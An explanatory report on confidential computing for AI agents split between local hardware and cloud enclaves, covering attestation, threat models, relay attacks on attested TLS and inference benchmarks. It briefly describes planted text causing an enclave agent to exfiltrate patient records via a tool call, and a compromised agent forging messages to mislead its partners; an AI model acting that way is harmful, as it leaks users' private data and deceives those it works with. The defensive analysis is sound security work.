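# AI agents split between local hardware and confidential-computing enclaves: threat model and guarantees

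## The two agents, their possible attackers and how attestation works

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model plans a task, calls tools such as a search engine or a database, keeps notes and works through many steps with little human supervision. Because the model may need more computing power than a laptop or office server can supply, some designs divide the work between two agents. The local agent runs on hardware that the user or the user's organisation controls. The enclave agent runs in a cloud data centre, inside a part of the computer whose memory the processor shields from the rest of the machine, including the cloud operator's software. This shielded part is called a trusted execution environment (TEE) or enclave, and the approach is called confidential computing.

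Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but not data that a program is working on. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, notes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the cloud operator can read the memory of an ordinary rented machine without restriction. Cryptographic methods that compute on encrypted data would protect it without special hardware. However, *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey from Imperial College London, puts the overhead of these methods at two to four orders of magnitude, which rules them out for interactive work with large models.

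Because a user cannot inspect a distant machine directly, they rely on remote attestation. The processor signs a statement about the software in the enclave, using a key rooted in the hardware, and a remote party checks the signature and the contents. A valid attestation supports only the claim that hardware of a known kind loaded known code in a known configuration. It does not show that the code is good, that the machine is still sound some time after launch, or that the service will stay available. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* also applies the word "attestation" to assurances about a model's performance, fairness and robustness, which a hardware signature does not provide.

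### A clinic and an insurance appeal

Suppose an insurer has refused to pay for a patient's treatment and the patient's clinic wants to appeal. The clinic's local agent runs on an office server and holds the patient records. Drafting a good appeal takes a larger model than the server can run, so the local agent sends the relevant records to an enclave agent on a rented cloud machine and receives a draft. While drafting, the enclave agent consults outside tools, such as another company's search service for treatment guidelines.

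Both agents must follow the same policy. Records may go only to an enclave running an approved image (the packaged software from which the cloud machine starts). Only de-identified text, with names, dates of birth and similar details removed, may go on to outside tools.

Attestation directly supports the rule about records, which concerns the software the remote machine has loaded, because the local agent can check that software before it sends anything. It supports the rule about outside tools only indirectly, because that rule concerns what the enclave agent does once it has the records. Enforcing that rule requires the approved image to contain a working policy enforcement point, a component that inspects each outgoing request and can refuse it. Attestation does not test how well this component works, so an image with a poor de-identification filter will pass as easily as an image with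 a good one.

Six parties have a stake in the arrangement, and each has something to keep from some of the others.

| Party | Place in the example | What it wants to keep, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| User | Clinic staff, acting for the patient | The records, the draft and the existence of the appeal, from the cloud operator, the model owner and the tool provider |
| Owner of the local machine | The clinic, or a firm that leases and maintains its server | Passwords and all other files on the server, from the enclave agent and everyone behind it |
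| Cloud operator | The company that runs the data centre | Other customers' data and the details of its hosts, from the clinic |
| Chip maker | The company that designed the processor and vouches for its keys | The private keys behind attestation, from everyone |
| Model owner | The company whose language model drafts the appeal | The model's weights and standing instructions, from the cloud operator and from the clinic |
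| Tool provider | The company behind the guideline search | Its database and access credentials, from anyone without a licence |

Some of these wishes conflict. The clinic would like to examine everything in the image, while the model owner would like nobody to see the weights. A common solution is to publish the image without the weights, deliver the weights encrypted, and release the decryption key only after the enclave has passed attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the reference document on attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. It lists model protection as a use case and counts the customer among the possible attackers. One enclave may thus have to convince both the clinic that its records are protected and the model owner that its weights are.

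The user and the owner of the local machine may also be different people. A maintenance contractor with administrator rights on the office server can read the records there before any enclave is involved.

### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and what they rest on

An enclave shares its processor and memory chips with the rest of the computer. Access controls in the processor and a memory encryption engine keep it separate. According to ANSSI, the processor reads data from memory and decrypts them with a key specific to the workload, the workload operates on them in isolation from other code, and the hardware encrypts the results as they go back to memory. Software outside the enclave cannot access the key, whatever its privileges. That includes the hypervisor, the program a cloud operator uses to run many customers' virtual machines on one physical computer.

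Intel's SGX, the older design, protects a selected part of a single program. This keeps the protected code small enough to review, but developers have to split their applications in two. AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. This is called a confidential virtual machine. Existing software runs in it without changes, which suits an agent made up of a model server, a memory store and tool connectors. Large models also need graphics processors. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode that extends protection to the processor's memory. In benchmarks that Forough and colleagues cite, this mode reduces throughput by 4 to 8 per cent.

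The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. ANSSI divides it into a manufacturer's part and a user-provided part. The manufacturer's part is the processor, its memory controller and encryption engine, and the firmware that the chip maker signs. The user-provided part is the software inside the enclave, which for the clinic means an operating system, the model server, the enclave agent and the policy enforcement point. A fault in any of these can expose the records. The trusted computing base is meant to exclude the host's operating system, its boot firmware and the hypervisor.

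In practice, cloud operators often insert their own code into the part that is nominally the user's, such as the firmware that starts the virtual machine, and ANSSI found that customers frequently can neither review nor replace it. The operating system is also a problem, because its developers wrote it to trust the hardware underneath. Reshetova and Bilbao note in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that the Linux kernel's threat model traditionally covered attackers in user programs and a limited set of outside attackers. In a confidential virtual machine, the simulated hardware may also be hostile, so the kernel has to treat every disk reply and interrupt as potentially malicious.

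Chip makers have also largely confined these features to server processors. As a result, the enclave agent can usually prove to the clinic what it is running, but the clinic's office machine can prove much less in return.

### From measurement to key release

Birkholz and colleagues name the roles in an attestation. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier checks that evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. In the clinic example, the attester is the confidential virtual machine that hosts the enclave agent. The relying party is the local agent or, better, ordinary program code beside it that cannot be manipulated by text in a document. The verifier may be a program on the clinic's own server or a service run by someone else. There are also two supporting roles. An endorser, here the chip maker, vouches for the hardware's ability to sign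 accurate evidence, and a reference value provider, here whoever built the approved image, supplies the values that good evidence should contain.

Attestation begins at launch, when the cloud operator's host copies the image into memory and hands it to the TEE. The TEE then computes a cryptographic hash of the contents, called the measurement. The clinic does not need to trust the host for this step, because changing a single bit of the image produces a different hash.

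When the local agent wants to send records, the verifier generates a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted, and sends it to the enclave. The enclave asks the hardware for a signed report. In simplified notation the evidence is

*E* = Sign(*K*; *m*, *p*, *n*, *c*)

where *K* is the attestation key in the hardware, *m* the measurement, *p* the state of the platform (processor model, firmware version, whether protection is switched on), *n* the nonce and *c* a value that ties the encrypted connection to the attested machine. Without *n*, the operator could record good evidence once and replay it for ever.

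The verifier then appraises the evidence. It follows the signature through a chain of certificates to the chip maker's public root key and confirms that *n* is the number it has just sent. It looks for *m* among the reference values (for the clinic, the list of approved images). It compares *p* with a minimum, so that a processor with outdated and vulnerable firmware fails. ANSSI calls checking options and versions tedious and error-prone. A 2026 draft among the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* says it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise evidence, and gives this as the reason for using a verifier.

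The verifier then produces a signed attestation result, which can reach the clinic by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model, the enclave sends its evidence to the local agent, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. In the passport model, the enclave gets a result from the verifier in advance and presents it to anyone who asks. This saves time when many clinics use the same enclave, but the result can go out of date, so each relying party has to decide how old a result it will accept.

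After a positive result, the local agent applies its own policy to decide whether to proceed to key release, which means handing over a secret only if a check has passed. For example, it might encrypt the records under a one-time key and send that key to the enclave over the attested connection. Secrets have to arrive after launch because the image cannot hide them. ANSSI points out that the code is stored unencrypted on the operator's disks before it starts, so any administrator could read a password or key inside it. The holder of a secret should release it only after both the hardware and the software have passed.

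The enclave's protection depends heavily on who runs the verifier and the key store. *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), part of a draft framework from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists the verification service as a possible adversary when a cloud operator or a chip maker runs it. A coerced or compromised service could issue a valid-looking result for the wrong machine. If the clinic relies on its cloud operator's verification service, the operator is back inside the trusted computing base, although the enclave was supposed to remove it. ANSSI makes the same objection to the operator's key management services. A clinic that runs its own verifier and key store avoids the problem, but it must do the expert work itself, and an outage of its own server also stops the enclave agent.

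The steps build on one another, and a customer can stop early. In ANSSI's view, switching on a confidential virtual machine without attestation or conditional key release gives only limited guarantees. The industry's own association, the Confidential Computing Consortium, says in *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) that the security benefit grows with the level of integration.

### Four kinds of adversary

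Forough and colleagues rank attackers by strength. The external attacker controls no privileged software and works through inputs. For example, it might plant text in an online guideline, and the enclave agent's model would then follow that text as if it were an instruction. The compromised co-tenant rents a virtual machine on the same physical computer and tries to infer secrets from shared caches or memory traffic. The malicious infrastructure operator controls the hypervisor, the management software and the hardware configuration. The compromised agent takes part in the workflow and can forge messages, plant false context in shared memory and mislead its partners.

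For the enclave agent, that compromised agent can be the clinic's own local agent. Malware on the office server could feed invented diagnoses into the appeal. It could also skip the attestation check and send the records anywhere, because the same server applies the records rule.

Confidential computing is designed to protect against a malicious operator. According to the survey, it also provides meaningful protection against a co-tenant and a basis for trust between agents, because each can prove what code it runs, but it does not protect a model from the effects of hostile text. An enclave can keep the operator from reading the prompt while the agent inside follows a planted instruction to send the records out through a tool call.

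ANSSI is harsher about the central case, holding that the technology is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. It tells users not to rely on the technology if they regard the cloud provider as potentially hostile. This is compatible with the survey, which describes what the architecture is for under stated assumptions, whereas ANSSI judges a ten-year record in which researchers have regularly circumvented these protections. ANSSI still recommends confidential virtual machines as an additional layer because they make it harder to read memory directly or attack from a neighbouring machine. For the clinic, an enclave is therefore a sensible precaution with an operator it broadly trusts. If it expects the operator to target its records, it needs a different operator or its own hardware.

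Other threat models include attackers outside the four classes. MITRE adds malicious insiders at the customer, such as a clinic employee with valid credentials who deploys an altered image. ANSSI adds the manufacturer and its supply chain, meaning anyone who can obtain the private keys in the hardware or force a supplier to misuse them. The chip vendors' security targets exclude this case. MITRE excludes physical attacks because the cloud provider's physical security should deal with them, although a malicious insider at the provider is first on its list of adversaries.

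### Nine goals, applied to the clinic

Forough and colleagues break security into nine goals that are specific enough to test a design against. Each has a concrete meaning for the insurance appeal.

| Goal | What it requires in the clinic example |
|---|---|
| Input confidentiality | The cloud operator cannot read the records, the request or the search results on their way into the model |
| Model confidentiality | Neither the operator nor the clinic can copy the model's weights or its standing instructions |
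| Execution integrity | The approved image runs as the clinic intended, with its de-identification filter in place |
| Memory confidentiality | Outsiders cannot read the conversation, the model's working cache or stored notes from earlier appeals |
| Tool-call integrity | Nobody on the host can alter a guideline search, and a search leaves the enclave only if the policy permits it |
| Message authenticity | The draft really comes from the enclave agent, and the request really comes from the clinic's local agent |
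| Provenance | The clinic can trace a passage in the draft to its source and to the attested components that handled it |
| Freshness | The attestation, the search results and the draft are current, and nobody has replayed old ones |
| Side-channel resistance | Timing, memory access patterns and similar signals do not give away the patient's condition |

The confidentiality goals cover content but not traffic patterns. An operator who cannot read the content may still see which tool the enclave agent contacted, how often and when. If the search service specialises in oncology, this pattern alone reveals something about the patient. Hiding it takes separate measures, such as dummy traffic or delays.

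Progress on the nine goals is uneven. Forough and colleagues compared seven research systems and rated whether each covers each goal directly, partly or not at all. None directly covers freshness or side-channel resistance. One directly covers memory confidentiality, and two cover tool-call integrity. Coverage is best for the privacy of a single model call, because most earlier research worked on that problem. The ratings are based on Forough and colleagues' reading of published designs, not on tests, and several of the seven systems were not designed to protect a complete agent.

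### The assumptions, and what a passed check leaves open

All of these guarantees depend on four assumptions that Forough and colleagues state. They assume that the hardware's root of trust, including its measurement and attestation functions, works as specified, and that the measured code is the code the relying party intends to trust. They also assume that the standard cryptography behind channels, signatures and tokens is secure, and that the verifier correctly checks results, freshness and policy before anyone releases a secret or accepts a delegated result. They call these assumptions conventional for the field and add that the guarantees weaken if any of them fails.

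The clinic can do little about the hardware or the cryptography except install updates and refuse old firmware. The assumption about the code, however, requires people to read the source, build the image, confirm that the build yields the published hash and add that hash to the approved list. A model poisoned during training, or a server program that had a back door before it was measured, will still attest correctly and run with the flaw intact. The hash only identifies the code, so any judgement of its quality has to rest on other evidence, such as reviews, reproducible builds or records of how the model was trained.

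The measurement also covers only the contents of memory at launch, and software can add unmeasured memory pages afterwards. To address this, designers build a chain in which the measured code starts only components it has checked, and each of these checks the next. ANSSI found in October 2025 that no cloud offering for confidential virtual machines let a customer verify such a chain from end to end, and that the checks usually stopped once the operating system kernel had started. The clinic's enclave agent and its de-identification filter would normally run above the kernel, where those checks do not reach. In *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) warn that a clever adversary can exploit attestations that cover only a few components, and they argue for evidence from every layer. According to ANSSI, the technical means for a complete chain exist,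 and customers with enough expertise can already deploy them if they rent an entire physical server.

A nonce proves only that the hardware signed the report after the verifier sent the number. The values in the report may be much older, and Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that the attester's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence. For example, an attacker could exploit an ordinary software flaw in an enclave five minutes after it passes attestation, and its launch measurement would stay the same.

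*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to narrow this window. The framework, which includes a threat model by MITRE, adds monitoring of the running kernel and of program behaviour, and it withdraws trust when regular reports stop arriving. It is a public review draft, and MITRE has yet to test the proposed defences against a working implementation. Two of the three organisations behind it are companies, and one of them, Invary, makes a product that the threat model gives as an example of a suitable defence. MITRE's threat model excludes attacks that alter only an application's data, such as a flag that marks a user as an administrator. The clinic's equivalent would be a flag that marks a text as de-identified.

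Forough and colleagues point out that an operator may also be able to return an enclave's stored data to an earlier snapshot. The code is still genuine and the attestation valid, but the enclave agent works from an old memory, perhaps one from before the clinic removed a leaky search service from the list of permitted tools. To prevent this, the system needs a record that can only move forward, such as a counter outside the operator's control, and many deployments lack one.

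Availability is not one of the nine goals, and MITRE, ANSSI and the survey all exclude it. The operator owns the machine and can switch it off, starve it of processor time, drop its network traffic or delay the attestation service. Such disruptions can harm the clinic even if no record leaks, because its appeal has a deadline. If the approved enclave stops responding on the last day, the local agent can miss the deadline, draft a weaker appeal on the office server or send the records to some other available service. The shared policy has to forbid the last option explicitly, because an attacker who can only cause outages would gain most from it.

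## A laptop model talking to a model in an enclave: Secure Minions

To draft the appeal, the large model needs only the diagnosis, the treatments that failed and a few dates, which may take up three pages of a two-hundred-page patient file. A small model on the office server could find those pages and send only them. Minions, a system from Stanford University, divides work this way, mainly to save money. Its follow-up, Secure Minions, addresses the privacy of the data that still goes to the cloud.

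*Minions*, by Eyuboglu, Biderman and Narayan, describes two versions. In the simpler one, a model with 1 to 8 billion parameters reads the documents on the user's machine and chats about them with a large cloud model. This costs 3.3 per cent as much as sending everything to the cloud and keeps 87 per cent of the large model's performance. The small models were less accurate on long documents and on instructions with several parts.

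The second version therefore gives the small model only short passages and single-step questions. The large model, which has not seen the documents, writes code that splits them into passages and the task into questions. The user's machine runs this code, and the small model answers the questions in parallel. Only the relevant answers go back to the large model, which finishes the job or starts another round. On financial reports, patient records and scientific papers, this version reached 97.9 per cent of the large model's accuracy at 17.5 per cent of the cost. Local models below 3 billion parameters were too weak for either version. The paper *Minions* (2025) reports that cloud costs fell by a factor of 5 to 26 overall.

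Sending less of the file can still expose sensitive information. The passages that best support the appeal are probably among the most private in the file, and in the original Minions the cloud provider receives them in readable form.

### A chat protocol with an enclave at one end

*Mind the Trust Gap*, a May 2025 blog post by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, reports that most user feedback on Minions concerned private chat with a cloud model. Their response, Secure Minions, protects a conversation between a program on the user's machine and one model in an enclave. They left secure communication among several models for later work. The enclave consists of a confidential virtual machine on an AMD SEV-SNP processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor (GPU) in confidential mode.

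A session has four steps:

1. The client generates a fresh key pair and performs a key exchange with the processor's enclave, which gives both ends a shared secret. Because each session has new keys, someone who steals a long-term key later cannot decrypt old conversations.
2. The client requests attestation from both chips. The processor has to show that it runs genuine SEV-SNP with a specific virtual machine, and the GPU that it is a real H100 in confidential mode. The client also compares the launch measurement with a hash that the researchers have published.
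3. Both sides encrypt and sign every message and number it with a counter, so that nobody can resend or reorder old messages. The researchers call this counter a nonce, although it is predictable, unlike the random nonce in attestation.
4. The enclave decrypts the prompt, runs the model, and encrypts and signs the reply before it leaves.

Of the nine goals for the clinic, the protocol addresses the confidentiality of inputs, the authenticity of the enclave's replies and protection against replayed messages. It does not hide the model from the clinic, and the demonstration used Gemma 3, whose weights Google has published. It also has no tool calls, so the clinic's rule that only de-identified text may go to outside tools would matter only if someone connected the enclave to a search service.

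### Why both chips need protection

When a GPU runs a language model, a program on the ordinary processor receives the prompt, converts it into tokens (the word fragments that a model works with), loads the weights and starts each calculation on the GPU. Both chips need protection, because the operator could read the prompt in an unprotected processor's memory, and could read both the prompt and the weights in an unprotected GPU's memory or on its connection to the processor.

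NVIDIA's design closes both gaps. According to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, hardware firewalls isolate a protected region of GPU memory from the host system and its administrators. The processor's enclave encrypts data before sending it to the GPU, which decrypts it only after its secure components verify the environment.

There are other ways to include an accelerator (a GPU or similar chip). *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides them into native support and a bridge. With native support, the accelerator has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. With a bridge, the accelerator lacks these features or doesn't use them, and the designer attaches it to the processor's enclave as an extension. Each approach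 has two variants.

| Approach | How it works | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Native, one enclave | The accelerator alone holds the decryption key, and the processor passes on data it cannot read | Software on the processor needs no enclave, but it cannot process the data either |
| Native, two enclaves | The processor's enclave decrypts the data and re-encrypts them for the accelerator | The client has to trust and attest both chips |
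| Bridge, restricted access | Hardware or the hypervisor allows only the processor's enclave to reach the accelerator | Data cross to the accelerator unencrypted |
| Bridge, whole machine | The entire virtual machine, with its accelerator, counts as the enclave | The operating system and its services become part of the trusted computing base |

Secure Minions uses native support with two enclaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bridge is "not airtight" and may be vulnerable to side-channel attacks. A bridge also gives the client less evidence, because an accelerator without attestation features cannot prove its own state. It is therefore best suited to accelerators without native support, and to an operator the clinic already trusts to keep people away from the hardware.

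The same paper explains how to protect both a model owner and a user. The enclave program should be a generic loader that holds no secrets and decrypts both the weights and the prompts inside the enclave. All parties need to be able to read its source code and be sure that the running program matches it, because a party that built the image alone could add a hidden function. The cleanest solution is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the source and compares the result.

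Pattern Labs and Anthropic also discuss where to keep the key to the weights. A cloud provider's key store is convenient, but the provider could use it to decrypt the weights. A server run by the model owner removes that risk, but it is difficult to engineer and needs an external connection that must be secured. The key store can also run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it. They consider this option effectively mandatory for the two highest of RAND's five security levels for model weights. Wherever the key store runs, it must not release the key to old enclave images with known flaws. Otherwise an attacker can start a vulnerable image, which still attests correctly, and obtain the key through it.

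### How genuine evidence can come from the wrong machine

All this protection is useless if the encrypted connection ends somewhere other than the enclave. Suppose that the clinic's local agent checks the evidence and the connection separately, and that an attacker can redirect the clinic's network traffic. The attack then runs as follows:

1. The local agent opens an encrypted connection, which ends at the attacker's machine. The attacker opens a second connection to the real enclave.
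2. The local agent sends a fresh random number, *n*, and asks for evidence. The attacker forwards *n* to the enclave.
3. The enclave returns genuine evidence that contains *n* and the approved measurement. The attacker forwards it to the clinic.
4. Every check succeeds, so the local agent sends the patient records. The attacker decrypts and copies them, then encrypts them again for the enclave.
5. The enclave drafts the letter and the attacker passes it back. The clinic receives exactly the draft it expected.

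Checking freshness does not help, because the attacker obtains the evidence live. The value *c* in the signed report must also tie the evidence to a connection. If the enclave puts a hash of its public key for the connection into *c*, the local agent can check that hash against the key at the other end of its connection. The attacker's key produces a different hash, and the attacker cannot change *c* without invalidating the hardware's signature. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), by Intel researchers, warned of such relays and introduced a scheme called RA-TLS. Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol behind HTTPS.

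How much *c* protects depends on which key it covers. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, reduce the attack to the resources an attacker needs. Let *T* be the ability to pass the client's identity check, for example by holding the private key of the server's certificate. Let *R* be access to a live enclave that the client's policy accepts, in an arrangement that lets the attacker recover the request. Let *B* be a copy of the secret that the evidence vouches for, and *R*₀ an ordinary computer. Either of two combinations is then sufficient:

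*T* ∧ *R* ⇒ the relay succeeds

*T* ∧ *R*₀ ∧ *B* ⇒ the relay succeeds

Some designs use a single long-lived key both for the server's certificate and for the binding in the evidence. An attacker who steals this key gains both *T* and *B* and can run the relay from any computer. If a copy of the key exists outside the enclave, such as on a load balancer, the attacker can steal it without attacking the enclave.

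To avoid this, Gu and colleagues built TLSLatch, which attests a key used for only one connection. In TLS 1.3, the client sends *X* = *g*^*x* and the server sends *Y* = *g*^*y*. Each keeps its exponent secret, and both derive the encryption keys from *g*^*xy*. TLSLatch obtains evidence that *Y* originated inside the enclave and holds back the client's outgoing data until that evidence passes verification. The server still proves its identity with its certificate, but a stolen certificate key is no longer enough to impersonate it. Existing applications and TLS software need no changes. In tests on a Hygon processor, a Chinese design with confidential virtual machines, 1-kilobyte requests took 57 to 66 per cent less time than with an existing tool that wraps the connection in a second, attested tunnel.

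The published description of Secure Minions doesn't make clear whether the attestation evidence covers the session's keys. It could, because the key exchange comes before attestation. However, Biderman and colleagues write that "a unique public key that identifies the remote client" signs the attestation report, although signing requires a private key and the client is not the party giving evidence. They probably mean that the report includes a key from the exchange. *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments*, a workshop paper on a closely related prototype called TEEChat, lists binding the client to the enclave through attestation and key exchange as the prototype's first function. Before using either prototype, a clinic would have to check the code to confirm exactly what the signed report contains.

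### Formal analysis of attested TLS

Researchers use the term "attested TLS" for any combination of attestation with a TLS connection. Several groups have tested such designs, with poor results, using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks by someone who controls the network.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses RA-TLS and a draft IETF protocol, which both replace the server's certificate with attestation evidence. With this substitution, the client learns that a genuine enclave runs the expected code, but not whose enclave it is, so an attacker can divert the connection to a different server. Sardar (2025) distinguishes diversion within a data centre from diversion to another one.

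The clinic may lose little if the other machine is equally secure. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for certifying which organisation owns a machine, treats diversion as a threat only when the connection ends at a machine that an attacker can physically tamper with. An attacker could realistically meet that condition by buying a suitable server and running the approved image on it. The remedy is to keep the ordinary certificate and add the evidence to it.

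Relays proved harder to prevent. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two ends agree on keys, and many designs send the evidence during this handshake to save time. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports ProVerif tests of seven candidate values for *c*, including the client's random numbers, the server's public key and combinations of these. All seven were insecure when the attacker obtains the enclave's temporary private key, because the attacker can then make a client accept evidence from a different machine. Evidence sent during the handshake also predates the final keys for the application's data, and the researchers doubt that it alone can ever be tied firmly to those keys.

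How serious this is depends on how easily the temporary key could leak. The key is stored inside the enclave, so an attacker who can read enclave memory already has access to the records there. But the key could also leak through weak random numbers. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could return insufficiently random values while signalling success, though they add that this does not prove any particular attested TLS product was compromised. A leak can affect more than one conversation, because the attacker can use the key to impersonate the enclave to other clients.

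Vendors have confirmed the main finding. Cocos AI, which runs agents in confidential virtual machines, published an advisory in March 2026 for the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2026-33697 with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. In July, maintainers archived the Confidential Computing Consortium's implementation, and an affected IETF draft was withdrawn by its authors. In September, Privasys, another vendor, moved two of its projects to attestation after the handshake. According to Sardar and colleagues, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's system are still vulnerable.

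The researchers' count of advisories, which includes several rated above 9, needs to be read with more caution. At least one of the critical entries concerns policies that fail to detect substituted software images, and another concerns a program that accepts evidence with an empty binding field. These are serious errors, but neither shows that a correctly implemented handshake design fails. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, the confidential-computing vendor Anjuna accepts that the vulnerability exists but argues that the researchers broke one protocol construction, not the hardware or attestation itself. That is a fair description of the result, but a clinic whose product uses that construction is still exposed.

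### What the IETF is considering

The IETF has a working group on the subject, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT). Sardar (2026) describes it as the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter. Its participants disagree mainly about when to send the evidence.

*Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending attestation evidence after an ordinary handshake. The client sends a request over the finished connection, and the server answers with a certificate message that contains the evidence, a signature, and a check value computed with a secret from that connection (IETF slides, 2026). An attacker in the middle shares one secret with the clinic and a different one with the enclave, so an answer made for one connection should fail on the other. TLS needs no changes, and the client can ask for new evidence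 later in the session, which suits an agent that works for hours. However, the client has to complete an additional exchange of messages before it can send anything confidential.

The rival proposal, *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026), keeps evidence in the handshake. Its later versions use a new binding value and add attestation after the handshake for repeat checks. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues object that the new value still contains no secret shared by the two ends, and that the repeat checks make attestation during the handshake unnecessary. Four people co-wrote both this proposal and the one for attestation after the handshake.

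In an earlier conference abstract, Sardar recommended attestation during the handshake because it combined high security with low delay. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues now call on developers to move urgently to attestation after the handshake. Both proposals are drafts, and the IETF has adopted neither as a standard.

### What confidential inference costs

A model inside an enclave works on unencrypted text, so its calculations run at almost full speed. Delays occur at the start of a session and when data moves between chips. In Secure Minions, attesting both chips takes 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat, including requests to Microsoft's and NVIDIA's verification services. For a letter that takes a minute to draft, this adds 3 to 10 per cent to the total time. Encrypting the messages adds only milliseconds.

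During the chat, the slowdown varies greatly with the model, the software and the load. Two benchmarks add newer figures. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented an H100 from Google Cloud. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, used eight B200 chips, from the generation after the H100. In the table, a batch is the number of requests that the GPU processes together.

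| Source and hardware | Model and conditions | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues, H100 with AMD SEV-SNP | 3 billion parameters, batches of 4 to 16 | About 28.5% slower |
| | 8 billion parameters, same batches | About 4.6% slower |
| | 32 billion parameters, average over all batch sizes, 256 tokens in and 48 out | 0.3% overhead in queries per second |
| *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat*, H100 with AMD SEV-SNP | PyTorch (a standard machine-learning library) without optimisation | 1.87 times slower |
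| | TEEChat, models above 30 billion parameters | About 1% more delay |
| Wang and colleagues, H100 with Intel TDX | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | First token 21.8% later, throughput 15% lower |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | First token 27.8% later, throughput 17.5% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid, B200 with Intel TDX | 8 billion parameters, one GPU, server software as shipped | Throughput 34 to 39% lower |
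| | 72 billion parameters, one GPU, patched software, ten input and output lengths | Median penalty 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| | 229 billion parameters, eight GPUs, tuned, long outputs | Throughput about 3% lower |

Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divide the difference by the lower throughput measured with confidential computing. The table divides it by the ordinary throughput, which gives the share of capacity an operator loses.

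Much of the variation comes from the way the processor sends work to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, because it travels over an encrypted control channel. In one test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the processor sent about 185 instructions for every step of text generation. The added time was therefore

185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms

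on a step that otherwise took 4.5 ms. A larger model spends longer on each step, so the same 2.2 ms matters less. Software can also record the whole sequence and submit it as one instruction. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Unoptimised PyTorch typically submits its operations one by one, which probably explains much of the 1.87-fold slowdown in the TEEChat paper.

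This account also helps explain why two tests seem to disagree. Biderman and colleagues found that confidential mode adds almost no overhead to large models, but in Wang and colleagues' test the larger model had more overhead than the smaller one. That larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so its steps are short for its size. Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause, and the two tests also differed in processor, software and load. Even so, the amount of calculation per step is a better guide to overhead than the parameter count.

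Heavy use can raise the overhead again. Biderman and colleagues saw significantly larger overheads at batch sizes of 32 and above. On Asad and Grunseid's unpatched server, the overhead rose less, from 34.4 per cent with 16 simultaneous requests to 38.9 per cent with 64. Confidential mode on that server made the GPU wait while each new token went back to the processor, and NVIDIA's patches removed most of that wait. With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them becomes the main source of overhead, and it reached 14 per cent for short outputs on eight GPUs.

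Wang and colleagues advise operators with similar equipment to reserve 15 to 25 per cent more capacity at first and then test their own workload. That is a safer starting point for the clinic's provider than the 1 to 3 per cent that Asad and Grunseid give for a well-tuned system. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, and their best results depend on patches that a provider may not have installed. Neither benchmark tests security. Asad and Grunseid also left out the time for attestation and start-up, and Wang and colleagues ran their machine with Secure Boot, a check on start-up software, switched off.

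### Who still has to be trusted

In their threat model, Biderman and colleagues distrust the cloud provider and the data centre's operators. They trust AMD, NVIDIA and both companies' firmware. They also trust the local client, because they assume attackers cannot run code on it. They describe the software as an unaudited research prototype for measuring delay and tell readers not to deploy it without a full security review.

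The demonstration aimed to exclude the cloud provider, but the researchers acknowledge that users still had to trust Microsoft's Azure, because its confidential machines included closed-source virtual-machine code and a full operating system. A launch measurement can identify closed code, but the clinic cannot find out what that code does. The client also compared the measurement with a hash that the researchers themselves had computed on the enclave. A reproducible build would let others check the hash, and a public log of software images would make a secret substitution easier to notice.

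Azure also helped verify the machine it was hosting, because part of the attestation went through Microsoft's own verification service. MITRE and ANSSI warn about this arrangement. Biderman and colleagues suggest that users inspect the virtual-machine code or bring their own virtualisation software and a trusted operating system. The clinic would also need its own verifier. Even then, the operator could see the size and timing of the clinic's messages.

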